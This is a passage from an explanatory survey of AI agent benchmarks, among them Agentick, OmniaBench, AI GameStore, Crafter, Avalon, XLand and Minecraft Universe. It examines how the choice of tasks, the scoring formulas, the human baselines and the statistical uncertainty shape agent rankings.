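Agentick, Berseth's suite of 37 tasks, gives separate scores for six categories of ability. The tasks take place on small grids, where an agent might push boxes, collect keys or herd sheep. A generator produces new layouts at four levels of difficulty, and training and test layouts come from separate pools. Scores use the same formula as human-normalised scores, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

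Berseth compared language models without further training, the learning algorithm PPO, and a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 250,000 examples of the hand-written programs' moves. PPO trained a separate policy for every task and difficulty, 148 in all, much as DQN had trained one network per game. The fine-tuned Qwen model had the highest overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.309 for GPT-5 mini and 0.287 for PPO, but it didn't lead every category.

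| Category | Tasks | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 8 | Qwen3.5-4B with practice | 0.568 |
| Planning | 9 | Qwen3.5-4B with practice | 0.557 |
| Reasoning | 8 | Qwen3.5-4B with practice | 0.445 |
| Memory | 4 | Qwen3.5-4B with practice | 0.413 |
| Generalisation | 3 | GPT-5 mini | 0.437 |
| Several agents | 5 | PPO | 0.432 |

GPT-5 mini, which had no practice on Agentick, did best on the tasks that require inferring a rule from a few demonstrations or coping with changed conditions. Copying expert moves evidently helps less when the situation keeps changing. This agrees with Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it, although three tasks are weak evidence about generalisation.

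At the "hard" level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always succeeded at a task that involves discovering which scrolls to combine, but all three failed every time at five reasoning puzzles, including one that requires colouring a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour. These were the cheaper models of their families, and Berseth didn't test the larger ones, so the results don't show that language models in general can't solve these puzzles.

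The category labels also need careful interpretation. The memory tasks are supposed to require an agent to retain information it can no longer see, but both harnesses that Berseth used with language models pass on only the current observation. The practised Qwen model still scored 0.413, so an agent can apparently earn much of the available reward without remembering anything. A low score, however, could be due to the harness. Berseth cautions that the six categories are not a validated classification of abilities.

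The harness had a much larger effect here than in Bandel and colleagues' study, at least for small models. Before practice, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to name an action immediately and 0.228 when the harness asked it to reason briefly first. After practice on 250,000 examples, the two versions scored 0.447 and 0.444. A harness that raises one model's score tenfold may not help another, so evaluators can't measure its effect once and subtract it from every score.

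### Which tasks, and how many of each kind?

Most suites contain the tasks that their designers thought of or could easily get. *OmniaBench* (2026), by teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, is meant to be more systematic. Its designers used app stores, product documents and lists of industries to identify 354 narrow domains of work and daily life, grouped into 90 broader ones. For each narrow domain, an agent searched the web for information about real products and workflows, and people refined the information it collected. The designers then used this to write small simulated environments in Python, with an average of about 65 tools each.

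In one of their methods for generating tasks, the designers start with a graph of which tools depend on the results of others. In a travel environment, for example, an agent might have to look up a booking before changing its date. The designers sample a chain of tools from the graph, write a request that the chain would fulfil, and run the solution to check that it works. Some tasks give the agent all the information at once, while in others it has to talk to a simulated user. A program checks the outcome where possible, and otherwise a judge applies a list of criteria.

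The full *OmniaBench* suite has 1,431 tasks. On a harder subset of 644, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 58.54% at the first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 57.14%. If we treat the tasks as independent samples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 1.4-point difference is too small to rank the two models. *OmniaBench* also reports persistent weaknesses in planning, following constraints and correcting course.

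This is much broader coverage than six benchmarks can offer, but the full suite has only about four tasks per narrow domain, and the harder subset has fewer than two. A law firm or hotel couldn't learn much from so few tasks in its own domain. The domains may also be less distinct than they appear. Changing a hotel reservation and changing a restaurant reservation could involve the same few steps, so an agent that learned those steps would gain points in both.

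Overlap is easier to see in Bandel and colleagues' suite. The Open Agent Leaderboard's data page lists an app-based benchmark, a web-research benchmark, SWE-bench and three versions of TauBench, which test customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. If all six count equally, the TauBench versions make up half of the average's weight. An agent that improves by 10 points on all three raises its average by 5 points, compared with about 1.7 for the same improvement on SWE-bench.

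Designers can defend giving customer service this much weight, since companies do use agents for it. Drawing tasks at random, as the Atari suite's designers did, prevents designers from picking favourites, but the sample still depends on who drew up the list. The Atari list contained 123 titles, all for one console, so even a random sample could represent only those games.

### A hundred games, two minutes each

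Ying and colleagues drew their games from app-store charts, which left much of the selection to the public. To rebuild a game for AI GameStore, they had a language model write a version in JavaScript and run automatic tests on it. One of the researchers then played it and described what was wrong, and the model revised the code. This took about 30 minutes per game. In a separate check on ten games, 25 people rated how closely the mechanics matched those of the original. The average rating was 85.6 out of 100, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

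For the main experiment, Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes each, and compared them with seven models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after every second. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose its key presses for the next second. Most models took at least 20 minutes on a game that people played for two minutes.

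The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which a few near-zero results can lower sharply, so it doesn't describe a typical game. On 30–40% of the games, the models got less than 1% of the human score. On most of the others they made some progress, usually reaching 10–30%, and on a handful of easy games they beat the median player. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

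Slow reactions don't explain most of the gap, because the models did about as badly in games that needed little precise timing. In a puzzle where players sort coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour a liquid onto a different colour, which the rules forbid. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game modelled on Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as though gravity didn't exist, or away from the targets.

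All seven models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to current models. The paper reports one later run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the ten public games inside Claude Code and scored 12.5% of the human median. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on the same games in the standard harness. The model and harness both changed, and the later run used about 60% more tokens, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The difference may also be partly chance, since there were only ten games and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.1% to 16.9%.

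Ying and colleagues had three people rate how much each game requires each of seven abilities, such as planning and memory, and found that the models did worst at memory, planning and working out hidden rules. The evidence about memory is the weakest of the three, because the games' average demand for memory was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and memory wasn't the main demand of any game. Planning was the main demand of four games and social reasoning of one. The hundred games include too few of some kinds to measure each ability separately.

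The short sessions also limit what the games can test. A two-minute session can show that an agent doesn't understand gravity, but not whether it can keep a business running for a year. Ying and colleagues list longer games as one of their next steps. These would cost more to run, so a suite with the same budget would have to include fewer games.

Because a new game takes little time to make, evaluators can replace games that models have already learned or that have become too easy. Two students also invented variants of 30 of the games. In one original, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In the variant, the cat can leave the platform to chase the mouse, but only after seeing it, so the player must keep track of what the cat can see. Unlike Procgen, which replaces levels but keeps the same rules, these variants also require the agent to deal with new rules.

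Replacing a suite's games makes scores harder to compare over time. A model that scores 20% on next year's games may be better than one that scored 10% on this year's, or the new games may be easier for machines. Testing people on the new games lets evaluators adjust for how hard the games are for humans, but not for how hard they are for machines. Evaluators could also run some older models on the new games, or keep some of the old games in the suite, though the old games would then become more familiar with every test.

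Each person played a given game only once, and the models carried nothing over between games. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent that has learned to aim in one shooting game will learn the next one faster. To test this, evaluators would have to let the agent keep what it learned and play the games in sequence.

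## Can one world hold many tests?

In a suite of separate games, each game has new rules and often new controls, so it can be hard to tell why an agent failed. A single world with a single score avoids that problem but reveals little about which abilities the agent has. Several benchmarks fall between these designs, with tests that share one world or game engine but score many abilities separately.

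### Crafter: one reward, 22 achievements

Hafner introduced Crafter in 2021 as a less compute-intensive alternative to the Atari suite. It is a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft. Each run takes place in a new world of grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies while it collects materials and makes tools.

The game has 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting a sapling, while collecting a diamond takes a long chain of tools and materials, as in Minecraft.

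The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in a run, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health, so a perfect run is worth about 22. For the main result, however, evaluators calculate a success rate for each achievement. This is the percentage of runs in which the agent unlocked it, over a training budget of one million steps. They then combine the 22 rates into a score:

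$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22} \ln(1 + s_i)\right) - 1$$

Here s is the success rate in percent. The formula is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

Suppose an agent raises its success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1%, or its rate for wood from 90% to 95%. The wood improvement adds five times as much to its average reward, 0.05 points per run compared with 0.01. But the diamond improvement adds about 13 times as much to the average inside the formula, since ln 2 − ln 1 is 0.693 and ln 96 − ln 91 is 0.053. Hafner wanted the diamond improvement to count for more because a first diamond, unlike a little more wood, shows that the agent has explored more of the game.

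The choice between return and score changed the order of two agents in the original results:

| Agent | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 14.3 ± 2.3 | 50.5% ± 6.8 |
| DreamerV2 | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 10.0% ± 1.2 |
| Rainbow | 5.0 ± 1.3 | 4.3% ± 0.2 |
| PPO | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 4.6% ± 0.3 |
| Random play | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 1.6% ± 0.0 |

Rainbow, a successor of DQN, had a higher return than PPO but a lower score. Rainbow was more reliable at several easy achievements, such as collecting a sapling, which it did in 97% of runs compared with 67% for PPO. PPO made a wooden pickaxe in 21% of runs and collected stone in 3%, compared with 5% and 0.2% for Rainbow.

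The error bars overlap on both measures, so the change of order is weak evidence about the two algorithms. Even if the margins are standard deviations over the ten training runs, the gap in return is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and the gap in score about 2.6 times. Hafner also measured the two over different periods, the return over the last 100,000 steps and the score over the whole of training. That doesn't explain the reversal, though, because Rainbow is still ahead when the success rates for the whole of training are added up, with 5.2 achievements per episode to PPO's 4.6.

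Hafner acknowledges that agents optimize this metric only indirectly. An agent with limited capacity may earn more reward by mastering easy achievements and ignoring hard ones, which would lower its score.

### Crafter since 2021

The best agents now beat the human score, though most needed far more training than the original budget allowed. In *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) presented EMERALD, which scored 58.1%, and called it the first method to pass the human experts' score within ten million steps. DreamerV3 had already passed the experts on return, with 15.4 to their 14.3, although its score was only 39.6%.

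The individual success rates make EMERALD's lead less impressive:

| Achievement | Human experts | EMERALD |
|---|---|---|
| Place a sapling | 24% | 99.9% |
| Build a furnace | 32% | 96.2% |
| Make a wooden sword | 45% | 98.8% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 26% | 41.5% |
| Collect a diamond | 12% | 0.5% |
| Eat a plant the player has grown | 8% | 0.1% |

The experts made a wooden pickaxe in every game. A wooden sword takes the same material, so they could presumably have made it more often if they had wanted to. If EMERALD had achieved the first three items in the table only as often as the experts did, its score would have been about 50%, roughly level with theirs. EMERALD was still far behind the experts on the two hardest achievements.

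Other agents have since done better on those. *CrafterDojo* (2025) reports a trained policy that beats the human expert on all 22 achievements. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 runs of Craftax-Classic, a faster near-copy of Crafter. But it had trained for ten billion steps, 10,000 times as many as Hafner allowed, and received a symbolic description of the world instead of an image.

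Crafter is therefore close to saturation for agents with unlimited practice, but not for agents that have to learn quickly. After one million steps, the best agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) earned 67.4% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic, slightly more than a human expert, but its score was only 27.9%. Researchers still use the million-step score to compare learning algorithms, as in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026).

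*Craftax* (2024) found that PPO with memory reliably unlocked everything except the diamond and the home-grown plant after a billion steps, and concluded that Craftax-Classic alone would soon be solved. The full Craftax is a harder successor with more levels, items and enemies. After a million steps in the full version, the agent in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) had a return of 7.09% and a score of 2.40%.

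Results with language models need a separate comparison. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) scores the models by the share of the 22 achievements they unlock within 2,000 actions, counting all achievements equally. Scoring 50% on that measure means something quite different from a Crafter score of 50%.

### Avalon: twenty tasks from one reward

Crafter's achievements all come up in the same run, so a weak agent never gets to attempt the later ones. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) instead builds separate worlds for separate skills. An Avalon agent's reward at each step is the change in its energy. It gains energy only by eating, and loses it when a predator attacks or it falls too far.

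The reward, physics and controls are the same in all 20 tasks, which differ only in how a program builds the world. For the "climb" task, the program puts food only where the agent has to climb to reach it. For "bridge", it puts a chasm between the agent and the food. The 16 basic tasks contain at most one obstacle each, and the other four combine skills, for example by placing several obstacles in a row.

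In Avalon, evaluators can study one kind of generalisation at a time. They can change only the layout, change only the skill required, or combine familiar skills in a way the agent has never practised. They can also widen a chasm gradually to find the width at which the agent starts to fail. An agent that moves from one Atari game to another, by contrast, faces new images, rules and scoring all at once.

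Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on the 16 basic tasks and tested them on all 20. They normalised scores against human performance, using about 215 hours of play by 32 volunteers with virtual-reality headsets. After 50 million steps, the best of three learning algorithms averaged 0.247 on the basic tasks and 0.027 on the four combined tasks. Agents trained on all 20 tasks did no better on the combined tasks than agents trained only on the basic ones.

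The low combined scores don't necessarily mean that the agents couldn't combine skills. An agent that gets past any one obstacle 30% of the time would get past three in a row only 2.7% of the time, even if combining them added no difficulty. Evaluators would need to test agents that are reliable at each basic skill to find out whether combining skills is itself difficult.

Evidence of transfer between the basic tasks was clearer. Agents that practised only one of climbing, descending or avoiding predators failed to learn that skill, but agents that practised many tasks partly learned all three. Shared rules probably helped, since what an agent learns about moving towards food is useful in every Avalon world.

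A world that seems to require a skill may still allow a shortcut. Some agents in Avalon learned to open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, which worked reliably but didn't show that they understood doors. Albrecht and colleagues also warn that Avalon's worlds are far simpler than the real one, so success in them wouldn't show that anyone had solved generalisation.

### XLand: comparing agents without a single score

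XLand varies the goal as well as the world. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built it as a set of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, coloured floors and movable objects, where up to three players pursue their own goals (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). A program builds the goals from simple conditions, such as holding the purple sphere or seeing the opponent, which it can join with "and" and "or". Hide and seek needs only one condition per player, since the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to stay out of sight.

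The agent is told its goal and gets a reward of 1 at every step on which the goal is met, for up to 900 steps. The conditions allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals. Some are easy to satisfy almost all the time, while others are nearly impossible, so raw returns on different goals aren't comparable. Stooke and colleagues compare agents as follows:

1. For each goal, calculate the agent's average return over many worlds, with the other players and their goals chosen to make that average as low as possible.
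2. Divide it by the best result that any known agent, or any random mixture of known agents, gets on the same goal under the same conditions.
3. Sort these normalised scores from lowest to highest and record every percentile from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers.
4. Call one agent better than another only if none of its 51 numbers is lower and at least one is higher.

Suppose the best known mixture satisfies one goal for 800 steps and another for 40. An agent that satisfies them for 400 and 30 steps gets normalised scores of 0.5 and 0.75.

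Three imaginary agents, each tested on 100 goals, illustrate the last two steps:

| Agent | Normalised scores | Average | Worst | Percentiles 0 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on every goal | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 throughout |
| B | 0 on 10 goals, 0.8 on 90 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 up to about the 10th, then 0.8 |
| C | 0 on 60 goals, 1 on 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 throughout |

The rule can't rank A and B, because A scores higher at the lowest percentiles and B scores higher from about the 10th percentile up. Someone who can't tolerate a complete failure would choose A, while someone who can check the work and redo the failures would probably choose B. Both rank above C, whose successes all lie above the median, where the metric doesn't count them.

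Stooke and colleagues rejected the average partly because it can hide failures. C has a higher average than A, even though C fails completely on most of the goals. An average also depends on how often each kind of task appears in the test, and the team had no true distribution of tasks to copy. The worst-case score is 0 for both B and C, despite the large difference between them. A single impossible goal would also give every agent a 0, so a learning agent's score would show no progress.

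Their rule also has weaknesses. Because it sorts each agent's scores separately, the 10th percentile may refer to different goals for different agents, so an agent that is "nowhere worse" on the 51 numbers can still be much worse at a particular goal. The percentiles also depend on which goals the evaluators sampled, just as an average does. Normalised scores fall when someone trains a better agent. If the best known result on the second goal above rose from 40 steps to 80, the same 30 steps would score 0.375 instead of 0.75.

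The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, in worlds and games held out from training. This breadth is impressive, although a single step with the goal satisfied counts as "some reward". The agent could also play hand-written games of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task often improved its performance greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

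All of these tests used the same physics, the same controls, and objects of four shapes and three colours. Other groups also couldn't check the results on their own agents, because DeepMind had not released XLand as of 2022, when Albrecht and colleagues compared it with Avalon.

### Minecraft Universe: who judges an open-ended task?

XLand's rules determine at every step whether a goal is met. Many things people do in Minecraft, such as decorating a cave, have no such test. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to score tasks both with and without such a test. It uses Minecraft Universe, a collection of 3,452 small "atomic" tasks. Each specifies only a goal, such as "mine stone", and leaves the tools, weather and surroundings open. Designers can combine several into a longer task.

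The tasks come from Minecraft's data, its wiki, older benchmarks and brainstorming by experts and language models. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a starting situation, including the landscape, the weather and what the agent carries. It then checks its own work for mistakes, such as supplying cows for a task about hunting sheep. If the game can't run the set-up, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again.

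GPT-4o also writes the marking criteria, which cover progress on the task, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. GPT-4o then scores the agent from 0 to 1 on each criterion, using one frame in every 30 from a video of the agent. An agent can therefore get credit for half-building a snow golem, which a plain success rate would count as a failure.

Zheng and colleagues compared these marks with the judgements of 20 expert players. For agreement on which of two videos was better, they report an average F1 score of 91.5% over the six criteria. An F1 score combines two kinds of classification error. The average covers only the 236 pairs in which the human judge had picked a winner, so it leaves out ties and pairs where both attempts were bad. Scores were lower for some kinds of task, including crafting, at 62%, perhaps because the important details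 are small.

For scores on individual videos, the correlation between GPT-4o and people was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity. The human judges correlated with one another only slightly more, at 0.83 and 0.69. This suggests that much of the disagreement about creativity comes from the question rather than from the automatic judge.

The first results included two versions of VPT, an agent that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing. One version had then trained further to obtain diamonds, the goal of the MineRL competitions. The table gives their marks for progress, averaged over 30 attempts:

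| Task | VPT | VPT after diamond training |
|---|---|---|
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Explore | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Find a village | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sleep in a bed | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Training the agent to find diamonds improved the steps that lead to that goal but made it worse at several other tasks. However, neither version of the agent receives instructions, so the one trained to find diamonds will usually look for them even when it is being tested on sleeping. Its low scores therefore show that its habits have narrowed, but not that it has lost the ability to use a bed.

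GROOT, an agent that takes its instructions from a video, had trouble when the same task moved to a new setting. It scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed when the bed stood in front of it on an empty plain, but 0.50 when both were inside a house. In the house, it sometimes opened a chest instead or walked out. Its average score over six tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.36 in the harder settings, though its score for mining iron rose slightly. Each setting had only ten attempts, so the changes on individual tasks are uncertain.

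### From one world to another

If small changes within Minecraft can cause this much trouble, a good score there may be a poor predictor of performance in other games. How well it predicts seems to depend on how much the other game has in common with Minecraft.

*GameWAM* (2026) tested an agent trained on Minecraft, unchanged, in VoxeLibre, another block-based game. In 20 attempts at each task, the agent succeeded 85% of the time at chopping down a tree and 80% at placing a block, but only 10% at killing a cow. The researchers chose basic skills for which they could translate the controls directly, and they don't claim that the agent would transfer to very different games.

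Transfer was much weaker when the new game required an unfamiliar skill. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trained seven copies of a model, one on each possible combination of shooting, climbing and dodging games, then tested them on one new game of each type. Copies without shooting practice scored 0 in the new shooting game. In the other two games, copies without the matching practice did about as well as random play. Extra variety could even hurt performance in the dodging game, where copies that had also practised climbing kept running forward and fell sooner.

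*Gym-V* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a model on one game at a time and testing it on four. Gains in the other games were mostly small, except in one game where training on any of several others helped. Training on FrozenLake, which rewards cautious movement across a frozen surface, made the model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

*IPR-1* (2025) helps explain these differences. It found positive transfer between games with different viewpoints or of different types, but often negative transfer between games with different physical principles. Knowing how objects fall in one game is useful in another only if they fall the same way there. This is a problem for every benchmark in this section, because they all vary the layout and the goal far more than the physics.

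Even a test on a completely new game can overstate how far an ability extends. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, an agent may succeed because it can already find its way around and use objects, without having worked out any unfamiliar rules. The test can also understate an ability, since an agent that understands the new game may fail because it has only ever pressed buttons and now has to move a mouse.

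An agent's breadth within one world is therefore reasonable evidence of how well it will do in closely related worlds that need the same skills, but poor evidence of how well it will do in others. However, these experiments follow only a few agents. A more direct test would score many agents in one world and in others, and check whether those with the broadest abilities in the first also did best in the rest.

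Hafner originally claimed that a learning algorithm that does well on Crafter should have a good chance of handling the challenges of other environments. He did not claim this for trained agents. DreamerV3's breadth supports his claim to some extent. But DIAMOND, an algorithm that outperformed DreamerV3 on a set of Atari games, did poorly in early trials on Crafter. According to Burchi and Timofte, its developers attributed this to its lack of an effective memory, which Crafter requires because the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

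## How should results on many tasks be combined?

An evaluator who tests several agents on many tasks usually has to say which did best overall, and the answer can depend on how she combines the scores. As an example, three imaginary agents are scored on four tasks, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human gets 100.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Worst score |
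|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 260 | 20 | 24.8 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 67.5 | 90 | 28.5 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The geometric mean here uses Crafter's formula. A has the highest mean, B has the highest median, and C comes first on the other two measures.

Ranking by the mean lets a high score on one task make up for any number of failures elsewhere. This makes sense for money, because a profit from one vending machine offsets a loss on another. But it is an odd way to measure generality, because A would still lead with a mean of 250 if it scored 0 on every task but the first.

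Ranking by the median assumes that a general agent is one that does well on about half of the tasks or more, however badly it does on the rest. If B had also scored 90 on task 4, its median would still be 90.

A geometric mean reflects proportional changes, so raising a task score from 10 to 20 counts about as much as raising one from 500 to 1,000. Ranking agents by it assumes that bringing a weak skill up to a usable level matters more than adding the same number of points to a strong one.

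Ranking agents by their worst score assumes that an agent is only as general as its weakest result. This makes sense for a buyer who can't predict which task will come up and can't tolerate a failure. But, as with XLand's goals, a single impossible task would leave every agent tied at 0.

Evaluators can also keep the mean but cap each score at 100. A then averages 35, B 67.5 and C 60, so B comes first. The cap is reasonable if nobody needs more than human-level performance, but it hides all progress beyond that point.

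### Geometric means and the problem of zeros

Geometric means are popular for ratios because the choice of reference can't change the ranking. Suppose agent X earns twice as many points as agent Y in one game and half as many in another. With Y's scores as the reference, X gets 2 and 0.5, a mean of 1.25, so it looks 25% better than Y. With X's scores as the reference, Y looks 25% better than X. The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios and takes the nth root, is 1 in both cases. In general, if a and b are two agents' scores and h is the human's,

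$$\frac{\left(\prod_i a_i/h_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i b_i/h_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The human scores cancel out, so two evaluators who disagree about them will still rank the agents in the same order.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a geometric mean in this way to compare how many tokens different harnesses consume. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, instead takes the arithmetic mean of each agent's improvement over a baseline. Under its formula, tripling an accuracy from 0.2 to 0.6 counts as a 200% improvement, but cutting an error to a third of the baseline counts as only 67%, and no reduction in error can count as more than 100%. Tasks where higher numbers are better can therefore dominate the average. A geometric mean of the ratios would treat the two threefold improvements equally.

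To keep a single zero from wiping out the whole result, evaluators add a constant to every score, as in Crafter, or set a floor, and their choice can matter a great deal. In AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues raise every score below 1% of the human median to 1%. If 35% of a model's games sit at the floor, a typical share in that experiment, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the result by

$$0.1^{0.35} \approx 0.45$$

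The best model's score could fall from 8.5% to about 3.8% without any change in how it played. The fall would be smaller if some of the scores at the floor were really between 0.1 and 1. A model with 40% of its games at the floor would lose more than one with 30%, so the choice of floor can also widen or narrow the gaps between models.

A higher floor can change the winner. If the evaluator counted every score below 20 as 20, agent B's geometric mean would be 61.8, just above agent C's 60. Choosing a floor therefore means judging how much worse a complete failure is than a poor result.

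### An average player or the world record?

Arithmetic means and medians of human-normalised scores depend on how well the reference human played. The Atari reference scores, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* still used in 2026, leave very different amounts of room above the human score. An agent that wins every game of Pong by 21 to 0 gets 118%, while one that scores 100 points in Boxing, where the reference human averaged 12.1, gets 833%. In an average over games, Boxing can count for far more than Pong because the human was weak at it.

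Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed comparing scores with world records instead of the usual human baseline. They found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the human baseline is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. The learning algorithm Rainbow had a median of about 200%, which sounds superhuman. With the records as 100%, the same published results gave Rainbow a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

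Records are also an imperfect reference. Each is the best of many attempts by enthusiasts, while Toromanoff and colleagues recommend averaging an agent's score over 100 games. Some players also took hours to set their records, whereas researchers usually stopped an agent's game after 30 minutes. This time limit explains little of the gap between agents and records. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, its median normalized score was 2.61% with the limit and 2.83% without it.

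Other researchers have also compared agents with human records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives the records for all 57 games and argues that only these records can support claims of superhuman play. *GDI* (2021) caps each game's score at 200% of the record so that a few games can't dominate the mean.

Changing the baseline can change the agents' ranking as well as their distance from humans. Suppose the record in the example is 5,000 on task 1 and 200 on each of the other tasks. With the records as 100%, A's mean falls to 10, below B's 23.0 and C's 22.8, so A drops from first to last. C now has the highest median, with 30, instead of B, with 23.4. An ordinary player's score seems the better baseline for claims that an agent can match people, and a record seems better for claims that it can outperform everyone.

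### How much of the difference is luck?

All of these rules take the scores as given, but a learning algorithm can get quite different scores when researchers retrain it. In 2021, reinforcement-learning papers typically relied on 3 to 10 runs per task. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how misleading so few runs could be. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets only two or three hours of practice. They drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what researchers with fewer runs might have reported.

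The median varied so much that the conclusion of an ordinary paper could easily have been wrong. It took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The sample median was also biased. For the SPR algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To compute it, they pool the runs from all tasks, drop the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, and average the rest. An agent that scores 80 on five tasks and 0 on three has a median of 80, the same as an agent that scores 80 on all eight. Its interquartile mean is 60, because one of the zeros falls in the middle half. The interquartile mean also varies less between samples than the median, and a few very high scores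 can't dominate it as they can the mean.

This makes the interquartile mean a good measure of typical performance but a poor measure of generality. An agent can fail a quarter of its tasks completely without lowering its interquartile mean. In the four-task example, B does this and still scores 90. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest reporting other measures alongside it. One is the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target such as the human score. In the example, the gap is 65 for A, 32.5 for B and 40 for C.

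Another is a performance profile, which gives the share of runs above every possible score. With one run per task, the three agents' profiles include these values:

| Agent | Above 0 | Above 50 | Above 80 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If one agent's profile is never below another's, the two need no further comparison on most measures. In large suites, however, profiles often cross, so each agent leads at some thresholds. A profile also doesn't show which tasks an agent failed.

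Agarwal and colleagues use bootstrap intervals to express uncertainty. Software draws runs at random from those recorded for each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the metric. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

Several published conclusions changed:

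- On Atari 100k, the published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of DER, but with 100 runs each DER may be the better one. Another algorithm, CURL, had appeared better than DER because its developers reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL's reported result.
- On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped strongly, although M-IQN's developers had claimed a better median.
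- On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.
- On Procgen, an algorithm called UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, an algorithm it had claimed to improve on.

The evidence was not enough to tell whether the newer algorithms were better. Some papers have followed the recommendations. For instance, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals.

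More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), which has language models build games in the Unity engine, measured this uncertainty by resampling its 77 tasks 100,000 times. A leading group of models stayed on top, but the order within the group kept changing. The scoring rule mattered less. Four ways of giving partial credit produced almost the same ranking of 32 configurations, and each kept at least four of the top five. Scoring rules are more likely to disagree widely when one score can be ten times the target, as with agent A.

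### When the suite contains the same task twice

Suppose the four-task suite accidentally includes task 4 twice. B's mean drops from 67.5 to 54, below C's 60, although neither agent has changed. If the suite includes task 4 three times, B's median drops from 90 to 45, and C leads on that measure too. Only the worst score stays the same, because copying a task can't change the minimum.

Exact copies are rare, but large groups of similar tasks are common. For example, three customer-service benchmarks made up half of Bandel and colleagues' suite. Evaluators often average scores within each group before averaging across groups. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) gives four benchmarks for computer-using agents equal weight, however many tasks each contains. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) weights the four domains in its full set by their number of tasks, which ranges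 from 50 for office work to 80 for coding. It weights them equally in a pilot set with ten tasks from each.

Grouping works only if someone knows which tasks belong together. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, wanted a method that adjusts automatically. Their "Nash averaging" turns the table of scores, S, into a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mixture of agents, p, to get a high score. The other chooses a mixture of tasks, q, to keep that score low:

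$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} S\, q$$

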